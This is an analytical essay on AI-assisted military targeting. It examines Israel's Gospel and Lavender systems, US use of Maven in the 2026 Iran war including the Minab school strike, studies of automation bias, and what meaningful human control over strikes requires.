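Israel's military has publicly described one such system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. DefenseMirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”* quotes a military press release of 2 November 2023, which gave the goal as "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview quoted by The Organization for World Peace that the Gospel produced 100 new targets a day, whereas staff had at times produced 50 a year for Gaza.

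*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

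That check could catch few errors. The army assumed that Hamas's military wing had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake, but the check could not show whether a man was a civilian. Suppose ten of every 100 marked people are civilians, and two of those ten are women. Removing the women leaves eight civilians among 98 people, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

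| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Gospel recommends targets to analysts | The military confirms it |
| Lavender exists in some form | The military confirms a database |
| Lavender scores people as likely militants | The military denies it; several groups of sources report it |
| Officers could approve junior targets after a 20-second check | Unnamed officers report it; the military says its rules require an independent examination |
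| About 10% of the people marked were not militants | Unnamed officers report it |

The evidence for scoring has strengthened since Abraham's article. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. In December 2024 three people familiar with the systems described Lavender's scores to the Washington Post, whose findings The Jerusalem Post summarised. The military's denial that it uses such a system is now hard to accept.

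There is less evidence about how carefully analysts checked the results. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that both accounts put a person between the software and the strike. They differ over what that person did, but both could be partly true, because officers may skip a check that their directives require. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

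### A score threshold is a targeting instruction

Officers reportedly chose the score above which the army could treat someone as a target. That threshold is a targeting instruction. "Attack anyone who scores 80 or more" describes a class of targets, just as "attack any launcher in this valley" does. The software then turns the class into a list of names, and each order to strike someone on the list looks precise even though no human picked that person out. If the officer who approves a name does not examine the evidence, the only human judgement about who should be on the list is the choice of threshold.

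According to one of Abraham's sources, officers under pressure for more targets lowered the threshold on days when they had run out. Lowering it can increase the share of civilians among the targets, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 people score 90 or more, and 500 of them are civilians. Another 10,000 score in the eighties, of whom 2,000 are civilians, and 20,000 score in the seventies, of whom 10,000 are civilians.

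| Threshold | People marked | Civilians marked | Share who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 12.5% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 12,500 | 31% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the list but marks five times as many civilians. The overall error rate understates how bad the change is, because half of the people added are civilians. Accuracy measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at another. If staff measured Lavender's 90% accuracy at a high threshold, the figure would not apply on days when officers lowered the threshold.

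The people who chose and labelled the training data also helped to specify the target, because their choices determined whom the tool treated as a "militant". Human Rights Watch explains that the tool in the 2023 presentation learned from people whom the military already suspected, then searched the wider population for others with similar characteristics. A source who had worked with the data team told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. An officer who set a very strict threshold would still have marked people who resembled these workers.

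Similarity to a militant is also not the legal test. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant may raise someone's score, but it does not make that person a fighter. The law presumes that people are civilians, whereas a high score means that anyone who doubts it has to disprove it, which an officer can hardly do in 20 seconds.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States has confirmed that it used AI in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, as saying in March that AI tools helped staff sift data within seconds and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". By then, American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in under two weeks, or over 400 a day.

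Cooper did not name the tools. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials identified one as the Maven Smart System, which helped find top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. Defense One (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude as one part of Maven. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Claude's role was to scan and summarise documents.

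American forces hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day, but nobody has established that any of this software proposed it as a target. WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, many of them children. Common Dreams reported that members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

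Albergotti's unnamed sources blame people. They think the military compound around the school was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could scrutinise. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before a strike. The analysts apparently missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures, as well as public information about the school. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report on failures in the military's databases, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

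In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*), rejecting the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its finding about the aim does not establish that the attackers knew the building was a school. If they did not, the order was as specific as possible, but the people who gave it were wrong about what the building was, the most important fact about the target.

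### How readily people accept a suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer.

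The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most knowledge. A short introduction to a targeting system could therefore make its operators trust it more than they should. However, the participants were members of the public, and trained officers might behave differently.

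In a smaller pair of experiments, Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one picture had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their decision. When the advice contradicted their decision, they reversed it in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it.

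The task was deliberately hard, so participants who were unsure of their own memory had some reason to listen to advice, and they had no way to learn that it was worthless. An officer who sees little more than a name and a score is in a similar position. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hurried approval of unfamiliar targets than about the judgment of an analyst who has studied one building for a month.

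### Fifty names or one class of radar

Suppose one operator approves fifty named targets in an hour, all from a machine's list. Another spends a day planning, then sends a weapon to attack one class of enemy radar in an empty area of sea.

| | Fifty named targets | One class of radar |
|---|---|---|
| What the order identifies | One target at a time | Anything with a certain radar signal in the area |
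| Time for judgement | 72 seconds per target | A day |
| Information | A summary from the system that proposed the target | Shipping reports, charts and tests of the weapon's seeker |
| Chance to refuse | Before every strike | Until launch |

If each of the fifty targets on a machine's list has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all fifty are right is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), and an operator who approves the whole list will approve five wrong targets on average. An operator who launches a radar-seeking weapon does not know which radar it will hit, but may have good reason to believe that every radar it could hit is on an enemy warship.

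On these facts the radar operator has more control, but different facts could reverse that. The fifty targets might be bunkers that the first operator had already studied for weeks, using the hour only for a last check for changes. The radar operator might have spent the day on fuel and weather without asking whether a neutral navy in the area uses the same radar.

This comparison is a problem for the first view. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule accepts the list of fifty but would allow the radar weapon only under very strict limits. Shany and Shereshevsky would add that the first operator can still spare someone, while nobody can spare the radar crew once the weapon is out of contact. But Lieblich wants someone to consider each case on its merits, and an operator who reads a score for 72 seconds hardly does that. Supporters of the first view therefore need to require the choice to meet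 some standard of quality, as Sharkey's warning about ranked lists suggests.

Supporters of the second view would favour the radar operator, as long as the area stays empty and the operator has considered everything that could trigger the weapon. Their limits on autonomous weapons do not apply to the list of fifty, but the ordinary duty to verify targets still applies. On the third view, neither order contains enough information to judge it. Ekelhof would ask what analysts and lawyers had done before the fifty names reached the screen, and Cummings would ask how engineers had tested the radar weapon.

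Devitt, arguing from the fourth view, would probably prefer the radar operator too, because the operator has done the thinking beforehand and at a human pace. A supporter of command by intent might also ask what the fifty strikes are for. If staff drew up the list because their superiors wanted more targets, approving each name does not give the strikes a purpose.

### Time, information and the power to refuse

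A specific order is therefore not enough for human control, and the radar case suggests that naming the individual target is not always necessary. Horowitz and Scharre's components of control already include informed, conscious decisions. To make such a decision about a target on a machine's list, a person needs enough time, some information from outside the machine, and real power to reject the target.

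An officer who defended Lavender told Abraham that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant. But if a proper check took an hour, a hundred officers working ten hours a day could check all 37,000 people in 37 days. Many checks would take longer, and some targets would move in the meantime. If the army could not spare enough officers for the checks, it could attack fewer people.

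More time does not help an officer who has nothing new to look at. If a phone's location raised someone's score, checking that location again does not confirm the score, because the person may have given the phone to a brother. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* reports that Israeli analysts had for years needed at least two independent sources before adding a target to the list. A second source tests the claim itself as well as the software's reading of it. Ynet also cites a former senior officer as saying that commanders often could not tell from reports whether information came from a person or from AI. A commander who does not know that a machine proposed a target cannot allow for the machine's usual mistakes.

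Officers must be able to refuse a target in practice, not only on paper. Abraham's source recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and a member of the Gospel's target staff, quoted by The Organization for World Peace, said that others judged them by the number of targets. Under such pressure, an officer who has a "reject" button may have strong reasons not to press it.

Rejection rates give a rough test of whether operators catch mistakes. If 10% of the targets on a list are wrong and an operator rejects 1% of the list, the operator catches at most a tenth of the mistakes. An army could also plant files that it knows to be wrong, count how many the operators approve, and remove the planted files before any strike. Results like these would be much better evidence of control than a rule that a human must approve every target.

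### Would people do better without the machine?

Defenders of these systems reply that people working without them make the same mistakes. People defer to a confident colleague or a file that everyone else has signed, and they get tired and angry. One of Abraham's sources trusted the statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People misread images even in calm conditions. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that human analysts identified objects with 84% accuracy, compared with about 60% for Maven, though AI has improved a great deal since then.

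If Albergotti's sources are right about Minab, the case of the school strongly supports this reply. People had years to examine the compound and still missed the school, which a simple internet search by a machine might have found. The strike is also a reason not to rely on time alone, because those years didn't help if nobody compared the old file with a new picture.

The reply shows that removing the software would not restore control, but adding it could still do harm because it lets an army attack more targets. Kochavi's figures are 50 targets a year for human staff and 100 a day for the machine. If the staff get 10% of their targets wrong and the machine gets 5% wrong, the staff make five mistakes a year and the machine makes five a day. The machine's mistakes may also cluster, for example around a training label that covers civil defence workers.

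Humans choose the higher volume and a lower threshold. An army could use the same software to check its old target lists for schools and keep the number of strikes low enough for people to examine each one.
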